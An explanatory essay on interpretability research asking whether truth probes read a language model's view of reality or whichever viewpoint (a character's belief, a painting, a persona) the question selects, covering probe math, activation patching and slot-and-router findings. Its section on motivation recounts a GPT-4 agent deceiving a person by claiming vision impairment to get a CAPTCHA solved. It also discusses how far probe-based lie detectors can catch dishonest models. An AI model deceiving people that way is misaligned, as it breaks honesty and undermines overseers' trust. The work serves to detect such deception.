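# Do Truth Probes Read What a Language Model Believes, or Whichever Viewpoint the Context Selects?

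## What a truth probe is and whose truth it might report

A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to tell what the model represents as true without relying on its answers. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The capable models answered blue when asked about Anna and red when asked about the fact. Suppose a researcher applies a probe to a model that has just read this text, and tests the statement "The cup is blue." Most people who build truth probes would want the verdict "false", because the cup is really red. But the model also represents blue, and if the question is about Anna, blue is the correct answer and the one the model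 is about to give. Should the probe's verdict change with the question, and does it?

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at each token: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms what is already there. Neither step replaces the vector. Both add to it, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes as

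hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + fᵢˡ

where hᵢˡ is the vector at token i after layer l, aᵢˡ is the output of the attention step and fᵢˡ the output of the feed-forward step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

The running vector is called the residual stream. Reviews of the field trace this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that all the model's components read from and write to this one channel, so information can persist from layer to layer. For example, if an early layer writes the colour of the cup to the stream, a later layer can still read it.

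An activation is the vector at one token and one layer. LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model used in many probing experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to choose among them.

### Training and grading a linear probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects statements of known truth value, runs each through the model, and records the activation at one chosen token and layer, often at the full stop. The model's own weights stay fixed. Logistic regression, the most common recipe, then converts an activation h into a probability that the statement is true:

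p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training statements, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A confident mistake costs a great deal under this rule and a hesitant one much less.

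Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler recipe, the mass-mean probe, which involves no search at all:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p = σ(θ·h)

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over the true statements, μ⁻ is the average over the false ones, and h is the activation minus the overall mean. If activations had only two numbers, with a true average of (2, 5) and a false average of (−2, 5), θ would be (4, 0), and the second number would not affect the score. A new activation of (1, 9) would become (1, 4) after subtracting the overall mean (0, 5). Its score would be 4 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 4, and σ(4) is about 0.98, so the probe would classify the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark preferred this method to logistic regression because, when some other feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid the overlap. The tilted direction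 can separate true statements from false ones well and still be a poor guide to the direction along which the model represents truth.

Neither formula is specific to truth, though. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) apply both with deceptive and truthful answers as the two classes, and get deception detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare eight published linear probes and describe this as mainly a comparison of training data. What a probe measures depends on the examples and labels used to train it, and on anything else that varied with those labels.

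Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false ones scores of 0.7 and 0.55. A cut-off of 0.5 is too low for these scores, so the probe labels all five statements true and is right about three, an accuracy of 60%. But it ranks the statements fairly well. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the probe scores the true one higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

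Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had the same problem with 245 sentences that a language model had written. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 64%, because it scored too many sentences as true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a higher cut-off, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but in reverse. A value far below 0.5 is more informative than one near it because it shows that the probe has found a real difference between the groups. Either the probe's scores are reversed, or the experimenter is comparing them with different labels from the ones they track.

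### Value decoders, truth classifiers and lie detectors

People use the phrase "reading what the model believes" for at least three devices, which would need quite different things from the activations.

A value decoder outputs the value itself, such as "blue" or "red" for the cup. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes an early example, a linear probe that predicts the final contents of a beaker from a model's encoding of a text about several beakers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more elaborate one, with one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country. It combines their outputs into propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). A value decoder only has to find where the model stores the value. It does not have to identify whose value it is, and after the text about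 Anna there are two colours to find.

Some probes' results also depend on the most recent question in the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares probes that must locate every object in a set of boxes with probes that need only identify the objects in the box being asked about. The second kind could succeed even if the model doesn't keep the contents of all the boxes in a form that a probe can read.

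A truth classifier takes a whole statement and outputs true or false. For "The cup is blue", it has to read the result of comparing the colour in the statement with the colour of the cup, and that result depends on whether we use the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its actual colour. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave each statement a separate label for each viewpoint. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is not looking. "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is then false for Noor and true for an all-knowing observer. The researchers trained separate logistic-regression probes for the two labels on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the parallel units that carry out the attention step. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's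 label accurately. For Noor's label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. The same formula, applied to the same stories and statements, therefore produced two working truth probes that give opposite answers about the milk, and only the training labels determined which viewpoint each probe tracked.

Lie detection is the hardest case, because it requires comparing a model's output with the model's own view. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. In the paper's example, developers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to accept the claim, or have learned to repeat it without holding any view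 on the matter. Fiction raises a different problem. If a model writes a dragon story on request, a truth classifier might well score every sentence as false, yet few people would call the story a lie.

These distinctions are easy to overlook in practice because researchers often build a lie detector by training a truth classifier and running it on the model's answers. This works only if the classifier's "false" label means "false according to the model", whatever role the model is playing.

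### What the early probes showed

Azaria and Mitchell started from the argument that tracking whether a sentence is true helps a model predict the next one. For example, a correction is more likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" than "The Earth orbits the sun", which might instead lead to something about other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later reproduced a version of this effect in a one-layer toy model. When true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements in the training text, and false alongside false, the model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, learned to separate true from false linearly. The argument explains why a truth signal should exist, but it is less clear that the signal would track reality itself, since a model continuing Anna's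 diary would presumably predict the text better by tracking what Anna thinks.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not strictly a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising patterns specific to the training topics. Average accuracy was 71% for the best layer of Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for the best layer of LLaMA-2-7B. When OPT-6.7B itself was asked to judge the statements, with a few worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was about 54%. The classifier also scored "Harry Potter is real" at 0.002 and "Harry Potter is fictional" at 0.93. It therefore seems to track what is true in the real world, but the statements were presented without a story around them.

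Marks and Tegmark tested whether one direction represents truth in general. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about city locations, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, and recorded LLaMA-2 models' activations near the end of each one. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations, which is hard to explain by shared wording.

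They also checked whether the probes were detecting how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely next word is "France", which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones when, as in this example, the more probable text was false.

In their most telling test, they added the mass-mean direction to the model's activations while it processed a false statement, and measured how far its answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. A score of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction learned from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33. The model therefore uses something along the mass-mean direction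 when it labels a statement.

Other probes generalised less well. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a popular test of model truthfulness. The probe was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%, which is encouraging but still far from dependable.

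Much of this work was motivated by the hope of catching dishonest models. Marks and Tegmark cite a case in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to be vision-impaired. The agent had written in its private notes that it should make up an excuse. Such notes won't always be available or reliable, but a probe might detect deception from the model's internal activations. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, detectors are one auditing tool among many, and a moderate signal is enough. Under the strong hope, detectors would support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence, whether or not the model is being honest. Cooney and colleagues think the weak hope is still plausible but the strong one is well out of reach for current methods.

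### Frames and the question to test

Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that the statements they tested cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", and they deliberately left out falsehoods that a model produces because someone told it to answer incorrectly. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises a broader worry, raised by two groups of critics, that a probe might find truth from some other perspective, such as that of a person mentioned in the text.

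A frame is a viewpoint under which a value holds, such as a character's belief, a story, a persona the model has adopted, or reality. Steele and colleagues use the word for belief and reality, and their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the idea to cases like a flower's colour in a portrait or in the past. The attributed value is something's value according to a character, story or persona, such as blue for Anna's cup. The actual value is its value in reality, which the text may state, as with the red cup, or the model may have learned in training, as with the capital of France.

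Default belief, by contrast, is a fact about the model and can be wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as the answer a model gives consistently as its ordinary helpful-assistant self, with no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question to check consistency, and they discard questions the assistant gets wrong, so the default belief and the actual value always agree in their data. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) similarly looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions.

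Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even if it suits the character the model is playing. They define it this way for safety reasons, because the user sees the same false content either way. Cooney and colleagues would not count such an answer as a lie if the role-play had led the model to sincerely adopt the false belief. Two groups can therefore run the same probe on the same transcript and disagree about whether the probe made a mistake.

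Steele and colleagues treat reality as one frame among others, with no separate axis of truth. In their account, a "router" at the question selects which frame's value the model reads out of a shared "value slot". The routed frame is the one whose value the model is about to report. If a prompt tells the model to answer as Anna would, the routed frame is Anna's. If Anna wrongly believes the cup is blue, the model's answer "The cup is blue" is true in the routed frame and false in reality.

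To test whether a probe follows reality or the routed frame, we can score it on many such items, where every statement is true under one and false under the other. The probe's AUROC against reality is then exactly one minus its AUROC against the routed frame. An AUROC of 0.9 against reality would mean that the probe mostly tracks the facts, 0.1 would mean that it mostly tracks Anna's viewpoint, and 0.5 would mean that it ranks statements by neither.

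## How language models store a value and choose whose value to report

A truth probe's output for "The cup is blue" depends partly on how the model distinguishes the cup's colour according to Anna (blue) from its real colour (red). The model might store each value together with its owner, so that Anna's blue and the real red are represented differently wherever they appear. Or it might store both in a common format and select whose value to use when a question arrives. Experiments by Steele and colleagues mostly point to a common format, with a qualification that is important for probes.

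### The test texts and the shortcuts they block

Each text, like the one about Anna's cup, gives one object two colours and ends with an unfinished sentence. The model's next word counts as its answer. The correct answer is the colour Anna believes the cup to be if the ending is "Anna thinks the cup is", and the real colour if it is "In fact the cup is". A third ending, "The cup is", doesn't specify which colour to report.

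A model could score well on such texts without tracking anybody's belief, for example by repeating the last colour it read. Steele and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the clauses and checked whether accuracy depended on it. In a related task about what a character had seen, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two clause orders. Three models with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) failed this task in one way or another, while three with 7 billion solved it in either order, so the researchers ran their main experiments on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

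Another shortcut is to copy the only colour a text mentions. One 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% on one-colour texts about what one character thinks another believes. When the texts mentioned two colours, it scored 28%, worse than picking one of the two at random, because it tended to give the real colour.

Many of the experiments used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. These models tended to answer questions about reality with the most recent colour. They did much better after a few worked examples, which the researchers phrased differently from the test texts so that the models could not learn a copying rule. With these examples, the models answered 82% to 100% of the belief questions correctly and gave the real colour instead in at most 3% of cases.

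Models treated the unmarked ending, "The cup is", as a question about reality. Every model completed it with the real colour, at rates between 75% and 100%, even though the text also stated what Anna believes.

### Swapping part of an activation

We can test where a model stores a value, such as the colour of a cup, by copying part of an activation from one run into another and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" in one run and "Anna believes the cup is red" in another. If we copy part of an activation from the red run (the donor) into the blue run and the answer about Anna's belief changes to red, the part we copied was enough to determine the colour. A probe can't show this, because it can succeed on information that the model never uses.

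The difficulty is choosing which part to copy. A whole activation carries much else besides the colour, and a single number in it usually reflects several things at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for directions in the activation instead of individual numbers. They illustrate the idea with a tiny network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

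h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where anything above 0 means "true"

For the inputs (0, 1), the intermediate numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) and the output is −1.2, which means "false". For (1, 1), they are (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, which means "true". Suppose we want to change only the first input from 0 to 1 in the first run by copying part of the intermediate numbers from the second. If we copy h₁, we get (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26. The answer stays "false" because h₁ mixes both inputs, although two 1s should give "true". If we instead copy the component along the direction (cos 20°, sin 20°), which equals x₁ exactly, we get (0.60, 1.28) and the answer becomes "true". The network therefore does store its first input separately, but along this direction rather than in h₁.

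In a language model, the swap looks like this:

h′ = h + R Rᵀ(h_donor − h)

Here h is the original activation and R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the part of h that lies along those directions with the donor's part and leaves the rest unchanged. These directions span a subspace of rank k. DAS freezes the model and uses gradient descent to adjust only R, making the donor's answer as probable as possible after the swap. Steele and colleagues scored the learned directions on texts not used in training. Their subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs, for example, had a rank of eight, within activations of thousands of dimensions.

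### A common format for both colours

If a model kept beliefs and facts in different formats, directions learned from belief questions should have little effect on answers about reality. Steele and colleagues learned one set of directions from belief questions and another from reality questions, then tested each set on the other kind of question. Their score measures how much of a set's control over answers carries over, so a score of 1 means that the set controls both kinds of answer equally well. Random directions scored about 0.03.

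| Model | Belief questions right before the swap | Reality questions right before the swap | Control kept in the other frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 97% | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% | 97% | 0.87 |

In all three models, the two sets of directions share about three dimensions. The researchers also found the result at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model, with scores from 0.80 to 0.97. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.94 when they replaced the colours with materials. The evidence is strongest for this larger model, because it answered the questions well enough on all five samples of texts. Qwen2.5-7B did so on only one, although its transfer scores were similar on all five.

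The text contains two colour words, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the companion paper, places the "value slot" at whichever one is relevant to the answer. On this reading, the two words share a format rather than a single box that holds one colour at a time: the same few directions encode blue in the clause about Anna and red in the clause about reality.

The belief paper is less clear about where the swap happens, because its methods section places it "at the answer token". Just before a model outputs a colour, its activation has to encode the coming word, and the directions that encode it would affect any colour answer, whatever the frame. If the swap happens there, it would be unsurprising that the same directions work in every frame. The finding is much more informative if the swap happens earlier, at the colour word in the text.

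### The frame is still readable at the colour word

Activations at the colour word do mark whose colour it is. Steele and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on these activations to tell colour words in belief clauses from those in reality clauses. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model they tried this on, the probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 1.000 at every layer from 1 to 28. When they shuffled the labels, the probe did no better than chance, so it hadn't just memorised the examples.

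The two findings are compatible because the slot takes up only a few of the available directions. For example, an activation could have one part for the colour and one for the frame, such as (blue, belief) or (red, reality). Swapping the colour part would change the answers to belief and reality questions in the same way, but a probe with access to the whole activation could still read the frame perfectly. The slot is "untagged" in that the directions controlling the reported colour do not also control whose colour the model reports. Other directions at the same token carry the frame, and a truth probe can use them.

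The model presumably uses the frame information. To answer a question about Anna, it has to retrieve blue rather than red, so something must distinguish the two colour words for it. Steele and colleagues did not test whether the information their probe found serves this purpose.

### The router at the question

If the slot does not determine whose colour the model reports, something else must. Steele and colleagues looked for it at the last token of the question, using an experiment designed to distinguish a choice of frame from a colour.

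A model reads a text saying that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, followed by "The cup is". It would normally answer red. In another run, the model reads that someone believes a hat is green. An experimenter can then copy the activations along a few learned directions from the hat text into the last token of the cup text. If those directions encode a colour, the answer should change to green. If they only select the belief frame, the answer should change to blue, which does not appear in the hat text.

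The answer changed to the believed colour, not the donor's, in 100% of cases on every model. The reverse experiment worked equally well, as directions copied from a statement about reality made the model answer a question about belief with the real colour. Each model was tested on 90 texts.

The directions that select belief are also largely separate from those that select reality. When the researchers substituted one set for the other, it had at most 0.16 times the effect of the correct set in their main results. That maximum came from Qwen2.5-14B, and the highest figures for Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B were 0.00 and 0.01. Additional runs on Qwen models reached 0.28, just under the limit of 0.30 that the researchers had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo families.

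These swaps show that an experimenter can change an answer by intervening on the directions, but not that the model relies on them in ordinary use. The researchers therefore deleted the router directions from otherwise normal runs. On OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2.2% on reality questions, as the model switched towards the other frame's colour. Deleting eight random directions, or a router learned for a different position, had almost no effect. Accuracy also collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B, though it started lower, at 60% and 77%. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the router is part of how these models work.

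The router does not simply detect the word "believes" either. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions learned from that word also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

One check failed on the Qwen models. Copying the belief directions into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answers. Steele and colleagues attribute the disruption to donor texts that produce activations slightly different from the model's usual ones at that point. So the swap seems to do something besides selecting a frame, at least in Qwen. The check was uninformative on Mistral-7B, where the learned directions preserved 66.7% of the effect and random ones preserved 63.3%.

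### Stated and inferred beliefs

So far the text has stated Anna's belief outright, but more often a reader has to infer a belief from what someone could see. In one text from the same study, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna painting. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The right answer is blue, but the text doesn't state Carol's belief.

Steele and colleagues learned separate slot directions for stated and inferred beliefs and tested each set on the other kind of belief. On Qwen2.5-14B, the directions for stated beliefs kept 0.74 of their control when applied to inferred ones, and those for inferred beliefs kept 0.79 when applied to stated ones. The two subspaces share about three of their eight dimensions, so the formats overlap substantially but are not identical. Instruction tuning made transfer less symmetric on Qwen2.5-7B, where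 the stated-to-inferred score fell to 0.47 and the inferred-to-stated score was 0.89.

The model processes inferred and stated beliefs differently before representing them in this partly shared format. Changing which painter the observer had seen switched the model's answer about an inferred belief in about 99% of cases. Adding a clause about who saw what left answers about stated beliefs unchanged in 100% of cases on Qwen and 95% on Mistral-7B. A model can still revise a stated belief when the text gives it a reason to. When a character with a stated belief about an object's colour then saw someone paint it another colour, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reported the new colour 91% of the time. When the character did not see the repainting, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time.

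Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give a more detailed account of how a model retrieves a belief. In a typical story of theirs, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to their account, the model proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second.
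2. At the word "coffee", it gathers the IDs of Carla and the cup. These serve as an address, stored next to the ID of the drink itself.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it builds a matching pointer at the end of the question.
4. The attention step finds the word whose address matches the pointer and brings back its ID, "second drink".
5. A further step of the same kind uses that ID to fetch the word "coffee".

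Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. Some of their evidence comes from copying activations between runs of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They ran the model on a second story with new drinks and with the characters and objects in reverse order, where the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the last token's activation into the run on the original story. When they copied it from layers after the 56th, the answer changed from coffee to tea. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to beer, which is the right answer to neither story. This makes sense if those layers hold "first drink" and the model then looks up the first drink in the original story.

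The pointer resembles the router of Steele and colleagues because both are located at the question and select a value without containing it. They suggest that the two may be closely related, but haven't tested whether the router works by steering attention in this way. If it does, the frame information at the colour word could be part of the address that attention matches against. This would explain why a probe finds that information there even though swapping the slot doesn't change the frame.

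Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that say whether one character can observe the other. In these stories, the model appears to attach an ID to the sentence about who can see whom and later use it to retrieve what the observer would have learned. They identified the layers where each stage happens but could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves.

### Paintings, dreams and the past

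Belief is one way for a text to give an object a value it doesn't really have. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* covers nine such ways, including paintings, films, dreams, hypotheticals, the past and reported speech. A typical text gives a cup one colour in reality and another in a painting, then ends with "Consider the cup." Probes on the activation at the final "cup" in Qwen2.5-3B recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible colours. After reading such a text, the model therefore represents both colours, even though no question has been asked about either.

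Most of these experiments used three models of about 3 billion parameters, smaller than those in the belief study. The researchers learned directions that control which colour the model reports for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them unchanged to the others. They scored the result as

transfer index = (cross-type rate − random rate) / (same-type rate − random rate)

where each rate is the share of answers that switch. For example, if the directions switch 83% of answers in a new kind of context and 100% in their own, while random directions switch 37%, the index is 0.46 / 0.63, or about 0.73. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism, so two of the three models cleared the bar only narrowly. Directions learned from paintings carried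 over less well than the rest.

Simpler methods did not find the mechanism. One used the difference between the average activations for the two frames, just as mass-mean probing uses the difference between the averages for true and false statements. When the researchers swapped activations along this direction in Qwen2.5-3B, 58.3% of answers switched, the same share as with a random direction. Swapping along one direction learned by DAS switched 88.3% of answers, and swapping along four switched all of them.

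Steele and colleagues argue that this sharing is compatible with the separate routers for belief and reality, because the sharing is among contexts that depart from reality, while the separation is between such a context and the default. They leave open whether the routers for belief and painting, for example, would separate in a direct comparison. Nested contexts have their own routers. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the router for her past belief had no effect on questions about her present belief, and vice versa, although the slot directions kept 0.90 of their control when transferred from one to the other.

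*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, reaches a compatible result by another method. It compares stories in which a character's belief goes out of date with stories in which a photograph does. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one group of attention heads in the middle layers tracks whether the belief or photograph still matches the world. These heads affect the answer in both kinds of story, even though a photograph has no mind or point of view. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer word. Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for mismatches between a representation and reality. Detecting a mismatch is different from routing, but both findings are evidence against a mechanism reserved for beliefs.

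The companion paper also tests whether a model reasons with the same colour it reports. The researchers gave models a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. They then learned one set of directions for changing the reported colour and another for changing the recipient.

| Directions learned for | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported colour, Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 0% |
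| Recipient, Qwen2.5-3B | 32% | 100% |
| Reported colour, Falcon3-3B | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient, Falcon3-3B | 29% | 100% |

After the first kind of swap, Qwen2.5-3B would call a blue cup red but still assign it to Anna, as if it were blue. On Falcon3-3B, changing the report also changed the recipient about half the time. Pythia-2.8b couldn't apply the rule to begin with, so it provides no evidence. The Qwen results come from a single run with one simple rule, but they show that an experimenter can change what a model reports about an object without changing what it infers from that object. The directions that control the answer may therefore differ from the ones the model uses for everything else.

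### What earlier belief probes add

Two years before the slot-and-router account, Zhu and colleagues used probes to recover both the observer's view and Noor's view of the milk. In their study, most attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct carried only the observer's view. The prompts contained a story and a statement but did not specify whose viewpoint to take, so this pattern fits the way models tend to treat a question as one about reality when it names no viewpoint.

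The model's answers had the same bias. Asked to choose between two descriptions of a character's belief, Mistral-7B was right 95% of the time when the belief was true and only 33% when it was false. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct this by adding various probe directions to the activations:

- Adding the direction for "true according to the character" left accuracy on false beliefs at about 30%.
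- Subtracting the direction for "true according to the observer" raised it to 49%.
- Adding a direction for "true for the character and false for the observer" raised it to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%.

The most effective direction was therefore one that contrasts the two viewpoints. We would expect this if the model had trouble selecting the character's viewpoint, since the probes had already found that viewpoint inside the model. But the intervention changed several attention heads at once and could also have altered the stored values, so we can't tell whether it worked by changing those values or by changing which one the model reported.

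*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using the same kind of story. Probes for the observer's view were close to 100% accurate, often from the first layers. Probes for the character's view were less accurate and worked best from the middle layers onwards, reaching about 80% on Llama-2-13B and 60% on Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on smaller models by as much as 29 percentage points.

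Probes for the character's view were also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers added ten random tokens or an irrelevant statement from another story. It fell even when the prompt specified that the belief statement referred to the end of the story, which should have made the task clearer. Stating the character's initial belief raised accuracy. Probes for the observer's view were hardly affected, and the irrelevant statement lowered their accuracy only to about 95%.

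Even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95% on the observer's view, which suggests that the observer's label is easy to predict. In the story about Noor, the pitcher ends up containing almond milk whether or not she sees the swap, so a probe for the observer's view can ignore what she saw and check the statement against the latest event. A probe for Noor's view has to combine the event with what she saw. Some of the gap between the two probes may come from this difference in difficulty, and not from models storing reality more robustly than other people's beliefs.

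### Does a fitted subspace show the model's own mechanism?

DAS searches for directions that produce the desired result, so it may find some that work in the experiment but that the model doesn't normally use that way. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues generalized this objection by showing that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they are allowed to use arbitrarily complicated maps between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

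Steele and colleagues reply that they allow only linear maps with perpendicular directions, and that they compare every result with random directions. They also point out that the belief directions work for reality as well and that the routers do not interfere with each other, although the training did not require either. Finally, deleting the router from normal runs destroyed the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

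The deletion answers this objection well for the router, though it covers only two models. The evidence for the slot is weaker because the paper has no such test for it. Geiger and colleagues' own work also shows why a high swap score can mislead. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode relations such as "dog entails mammal", with a perfect score. When they looked further, they found that the subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. Similarly, the swaps can show that a subspace controls the reported colour but leave some doubt about exactly what it encodes.

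The test texts are also narrow, following a few short templates and mostly concerning colours. Some experiments varied the wording, but none used natural prose, where a viewpoint can shift without a phrase like "Anna believes" to mark it. Most of the models had between 2.8 and 14 billion parameters, with a few companion results at 24 billion. Larger models from OpenAI and Google answered similar questions correctly, but Steele and colleagues could not inspect these models' activations, so it is unknown whether the models use a slot and a router.

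The most important limit for truth probes is that every value in these experiments came from the prompt. "Reality" here means what the prompt presents as real, so the model reads that the cup is red just as it reads that Anna thinks it is blue. Researchers train most truth probes on facts that the model learned before it saw the prompt, such as which country Paris is in. Steele and colleagues did not test whether a model puts those facts into the same slot when it recalls them, or whether the same router chooses between such a fact and a character's mistaken belief about it.

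## What shared storage predicts for a truth probe

Researchers train most truth probes on plain statements that include no separate viewpoint, such as Anna's or the painting's, so the value the model is about to report is also the value in reality. A probe could therefore learn to detect agreement with either one, and its score on these statements wouldn't show which. This matters in practice if the slot-and-router account is right, because the activations near an answer would then depend on whose value the question has selected.

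### A score with two parts

Suppose that a probe gives each statement the score

score = α·r + β·a

Here r is +1 if the statement matches the routed frame's value, which the model is about to report, and −1 if it does not. The variable a is +1 if the statement matches the actual value and −1 if it does not. The weights α and β set how much each match contributes. This formula and the numbers below are only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured such weights for a real truth probe against the slot and router directions.

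On plain statements, r and a are always equal, so the score is (α + β)·a and the training data determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose the sum is 1.2, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. True plain statements then score +1.2 and false ones −1.2.

Now the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, and the prompt asks for Anna's view. "The cup is blue" matches the routed value and not the actual one, so it scores 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. The probe classifies it as true although it is false. Other ways of dividing the same 1.2 give different results:

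| α | β | "The cup is blue" (false) | "The cup is red" (true) | Ranking under Anna's frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 | Reversed |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Lost |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | +0.6 | Correct, with a smaller margin |
| 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 | Unchanged |

All four probes give the same scores to plain statements. Real scores are noisy, but the problem remains when we add noise. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.6, the probe in the first row has an AUROC of about 0.998 on plain statements and about 0.08 under Anna's frame. More testing on plain statements would never reveal that drop.

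For a mass-mean probe, we can work out which weights training would produce. Suppose that r shifts the activation by a distance p in one direction or its opposite, and that a shifts it by q along a perpendicular line. The difference between the average true and false activations is then 2p along the first line and 2q along the second. Multiplying this difference by a new activation gives

score = 2p²·r + 2q²·a

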